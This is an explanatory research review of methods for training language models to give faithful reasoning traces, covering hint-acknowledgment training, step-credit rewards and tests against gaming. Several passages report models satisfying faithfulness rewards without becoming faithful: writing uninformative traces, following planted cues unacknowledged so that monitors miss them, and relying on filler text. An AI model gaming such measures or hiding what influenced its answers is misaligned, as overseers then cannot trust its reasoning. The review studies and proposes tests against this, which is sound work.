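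In a similar test, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original one. The model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, and it guessed. For instance, it wrote about a code comment when the changed question mentioned a professor. Hase and Potts suggest that this difficulty may also limit CST on general questions.

They also found that training on cues did not improve explanations on general questions, nor did training on general questions improve explanations on cues. So the 35 points probably reflect a fairly narrow skill at admitting the influence of a suspicious hint more than a general ability to describe how the model reaches its answers.

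### Training on the steps that matter

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, train on how much each step contributes to an answer. They estimate this contribution, the step's credit, as follows:

1. Stop the trace just before the step and ask the model for an answer, a.
2. Alter the model by making it unlearn the step.
3. Give the altered model the same unfinished trace and measure its confidence in a.

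If h is the question and the trace so far, and ℓ the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the credit is

c = |ℓ_original(a | h) − ℓ_altered(a | h)|.

For a one-token answer whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the credit is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10.

This adapts the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, who had the altered model answer without any trace. Keeping the earlier steps makes the method suitable for maths, where a step often builds on previous results. However, *a* is the model's guess before the step, and its final answer may be different. If the model would have guessed 17 for the triangle's perimeter and the step leads it to 30, the credit measures the step's effect on 17.

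Altering the model for every step during training would take too much compute. Li and colleagues instead calculated credits for 1,000 correct traces, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a small model to recognize such steps. They then used reinforcement learning that favoured short, correct traces. When a correct trace earned an above-average reward, they reinforced its unimportant steps less. When it earned a below-average reward, usually for being long, they exempted its important steps from the penalty.

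Training with step credits and a length penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's average response on six maths benchmarks by 62%, from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, and raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 73.9%. An existing method with the same kind of length penalty but no step credits reached 73.7% accuracy with 4,233 tokens, so the credits seem to have helped mainly by making responses shorter.

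Li and colleagues wanted to make reasoning more efficient and did not test whether it became more faithful. A trace with less padding may show more clearly which steps the model used, but it could still leave out a professor's influence on the answer.

### Satisfying the measure without describing the reasoning

A model trained on a measure of faithfulness may learn to raise its score without becoming more faithful, an instance of Goodhart's law. There is good evidence that this happens with rewards based on cutting traces short. One such reward, from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, increases with the change in the answer's probability when the trace is cut short. In their own experiments, training with this reward made answers depend more on the traces and made the traces more informative, without lowering accuracy.

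*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from using this reward to train Gemma 3 4B on puzzles. The traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only right answers were rewarded, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer. The acknowledgment rate for planted cues fell to 10.7%, from 20.2% for the untrained model. With another reward based on cutting traces short, it was 4.8%. The researchers suggest that a model can earn these rewards by writing uninformative traces, because its answer is then closer to a guess and more likely to change wherever the trace is cut.

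Their own method keeps every step but shuffles the order, and rewards the model if this makes its answer less likely. Training with it produced longer traces, 74% of which derived the answer, and raised the acknowledgment rate to 34.0%. But the model's score for sycophancy, its tendency to follow the cues, also rose from 0.106 to 0.218. If that score is the share of answers that follow a cue, the share that follow one without acknowledging it rose from about 8% (0.106 × 0.798) to about 14% (0.218 × 0.660), so a monitor would have missed more cases.

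The evidence on CST is mixed. The low false-positive rate on the sentence pairs and the success with unseen cues suggest that the model isn't just reciting the same admission every time, since that would raise many false alarms. But the rewriting instructions prescribe much of the trace's content. If the cue changed the answer, the rewritten trace contains an argument for the answer the model gave without the cue, followed by a statement that the model is switching because of the cue.

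After training, Qwen3-235B followed this pattern on a legal question. It argued for option A, wrote that it would answer A, and then deferred to a Stanford professor who favoured B. The simulator could predict what the model would answer without the cue by copying A from the trace. The trace is right that the professor's opinion led the model to answer B, but the model may not have settled on A first and then changed its mind.

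An example from the general version raises a similar doubt. In the original question, a parent says they no longer take their son camping because he knows how to swim. In the changed version he can't swim, and gpt-oss-120b rejected the parent's reasoning in both. After training, its trace for the original question added that a child who can't swim could still go camping. This helped the simulator, but it has little to do with the original question, where the boy can swim. The model may have learned to answer likely follow-up questions in advance. That would make it more predictable without making its trace a better description of how it reached its original answer.

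### Which held-out tests would reveal this?

An experimenter could delete sentences like "I would answer A" and see whether the simulator can still predict the model's answers from the rest of the trace. Testing with simulators not used in training, including people, would show whether the model had learned phrasing that helps only one simulator. Replacing the traces with another model's, as in the research on Normalized Simulatability Gain, would show whether training had made the traces more informative about this model or just about the subject.

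Tests that change the trace need controls too. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They gave it a bonus when finishing its reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short. The bonus made no measurable difference to faithfulness in separate tests. In the base model, replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting it short. Mendi and Bent conclude that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of text there, whatever it says. They recommend using filler as a control. They also recommend repeating training runs, because their results varied more between runs than between rewards.

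Researchers can also test a trained model with measures that were not used to train it. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes training that uses a fixed probe to filter out traces that continue after the model has settled on its answer. The training reduced writing after that point by 11% to 100% across four domains, and independent judges and further checks of the probe supported the result.
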